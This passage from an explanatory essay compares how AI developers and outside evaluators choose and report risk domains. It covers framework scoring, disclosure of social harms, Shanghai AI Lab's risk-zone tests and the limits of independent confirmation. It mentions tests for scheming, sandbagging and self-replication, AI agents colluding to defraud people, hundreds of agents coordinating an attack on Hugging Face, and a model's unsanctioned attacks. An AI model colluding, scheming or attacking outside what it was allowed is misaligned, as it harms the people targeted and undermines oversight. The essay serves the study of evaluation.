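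Developers were also poor at explaining what they had left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on this. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain which ones the excluded risks fail. Cohere did explain that it left out nuclear weapons and self-replication because the research on them was immature. Immature research is a reason to do more research, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

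Some of the scores look odd. OpenAI got 63% for its coverage of known risks, partly because Stelling and colleagues credit it with tracking sandbagging, self-replication and other kinds of autonomy, which are research categories for which OpenAI sets no thresholds. Google DeepMind got 43%, although it was the only developer to cover all four domains the study looks for. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind each score so that readers can check it.

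The study measures what companies have written down, and a company might do more or less than it wrote. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A developer could also score well for having thresholds even if it set them far too high. The ranking also depends on the method. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind.

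### Harms that release reports leave out

Frameworks cover rare disasters. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) covers more ordinary harms and costs. It draws on what developers reported when they released 186 models, and on 248 later sources. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers produced 17. The other 20 contained developers' results for both their own models and other companies'.

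The study covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results properly.

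Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail, while outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. The developers' average is hard to reconcile with the averages at release, which were 0.77 for academic groups, 0.56 for companies and 0.36 for governments. It may include reports that developers published later. Whether or not it does, developers gave far less detail than outsiders.

The gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort, though. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for each subject, and the papers' high average of 2.64 suggests that a paper on bias mostly didn't lose marks for ignoring carbon emissions. A developer's release report did lose marks for each subject it left out, so a report that covered one subject perfectly and ignored the other six would average 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43.

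Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content. Only 8% of their reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders could do little to fill that gap because the developers hold the information. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The early figure comes from only four models, but the decline also appears in later, larger groups. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its most recent one. Across all developers, bias reporting was uneven and recovered somewhat in the last quarter of the study.

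Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplayed bias because of the political climate. Another said companies didn't report environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Others said sensitive content gets attention because an offensive output can damage a company's reputation.

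Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are. But the fall in environmental reporting supports what the interviewees said, because developers had already shown they could report environmental impacts. Privacy is different because good tests are scarce, so a developer could be silent about it for lack of a method.

The study by Reuel and colleagues shows that the amount a developer discloses about a harm can fall without the harm becoming smaller or harder to measure. It can't show whether developers' warnings about weapons or hacking are accurate. The researchers collected tests that outside bodies such as UK AISI and METR had carried out with developers' cooperation, but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. They also scored how fully a report described its evaluations, not how good the evaluations were.

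### Seven risk areas tested in Shanghai

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published tests of 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. None of the seven wrote the list of dangers used in the tests. Models below a threshold called the yellow line were in the green zone, suitable for routine release with monitoring. Models that crossed it needed stronger safeguards and controlled release.

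| Risk area | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion | No zone given |

No model crossed a red line in the lab's evaluation. The clearest concern was persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its own list three months earlier. But a model could reach the lab's yellow line by substantially shifting opinions in conversation, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths. OpenAI could therefore accept the result and still defend removing persuasion.

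On biology, the lab, like Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, could neither rule out a danger nor show one. It tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, what they knew about hazardous agents, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. The lab said it would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen before it could claim more. Its results aren't a direct check on the two companies' warnings, because it tested Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, not Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

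Collusion stands out on the list because no developer in the table has it as a separate domain. The lab tested whether several AI agents would cooperate to defraud people. It did not assign a zone because it regards collusion as a risk to the whole system, which can't be judged from a model's capability alone. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The list would have given an evaluator a reason to study how agents behave in groups, though the fraud test would not have predicted that attack.

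The all-green result for hacking is out of date because it applied to models available by 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released its first model classed as High for hacking seven months later. The lab's list also isn't wholly independent, since the lab cites work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on frontier risks, and most of the seven areas it lists overlap with theirs.

### Why agreement can mislead

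An outside evaluator's confirmation of a developer's warning is worth less if the developer influenced what the evaluator tested. UK AISI's best-known results on Mythos Preview and Astra concern hacking, the danger that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced. That was a reasonable priority, since those claims were urgent and AISI has limited staff. But if a model is dangerous in ten domains and its developer names three, an evaluator who tests only those three can confirm them all and still miss the other seven.

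Outside evaluators sometimes decide for themselves what to study and report. UK AISI staff helped run the persuasion experiments after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and AISI reported Astra's unsanctioned attacks even though OpenAI had presented the model as better behaved than its predecessor. These cases are stronger evidence of independence than cases in which an evaluator confirms a developer's warning.

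Developers also control much of outside evaluators' access to their models. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which "may" include independent evaluators. Google promises to involve outsiders "where appropriate". An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result risks being left out next time. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in its report on the Hugging Face attack. The EU Code requires free access for some evaluators after launch, but developers still have a lot of influence over who gets access before then.

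Even an evaluator with full access and no fear of losing it may repeat a developer's mistakes if it uses similar tests. OpenAI, UK AISI and Shanghai AI Lab have all used capture-the-flag challenges to measure models' hacking skills, and Anthropic and OpenAI used questions from SecureBio to measure knowledge of virology. If such a test overstates how much a model would help a beginner, everyone who uses it will make the same error.

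In the invented example used at the start to value a warning, one model in five was dangerous, and a flagged model had a 43% chance of being so. Now suppose an evaluator also flags the model, using a test that, like the developer's, flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones:

- If the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the developer's, the chance rises to 0.20 × 0.90² / (0.20 × 0.90² + 0.80 × 0.30²) ≈ 69%.
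- If the evaluator in effect repeats the developer's test half the time and runs an unrelated one otherwise, it rises to about 52%.
- If the evaluator always repeats the developer's test, it stays at 43%.

In all three cases, the public would hear that an independent body had confirmed the danger. Reassuring results have the same problem, because two similar tests can both miss a dangerous model.

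### What an independent choice of domains would take

An independent evaluator would need to choose its domains before seeing the developer's results, publish its reasons, and explain what it had left out. It could draw on incident reports, complaints from people harmed, and specialists who don't work for developers. These sources would have made sexualised images an easy domain to choose for Grok.

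Outside evaluators would need access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, including access to versions without safeguards, and funding that continues after an unwelcome result. Reuel and colleagues recommend guaranteed research access and sustained funding for these evaluators. They also suggest legal protection for developers who disclose problems in good faith, which might reduce the incentive to say nothing. The law would have to require disclosure of some information, such as what a company paid its data labellers, because testing can't reveal it.

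Some testing should cover domains where nobody expects to find a dangerous capability, because without it nobody could estimate how often the published lists miss one. Suppose there are 20 domains that no developer has listed, and a model is dangerous in three of them. An evaluator who tested four at random would have about a 51% chance of including at least one of those three, and testing four more would raise that to 81%. Most of these tests would find nothing, so a developer or a busy institute would be tempted to cut them first.

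A public body would have its own biases. A government institute may care more about national security than about privacy or discrimination, and it may not want to embarrass a company that its government hopes to attract. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that governments should work with technical experts from outside the companies to avoid regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the industry it oversees. Having more than one body choose domains would help, provided they didn't all start from the same developers' lists.
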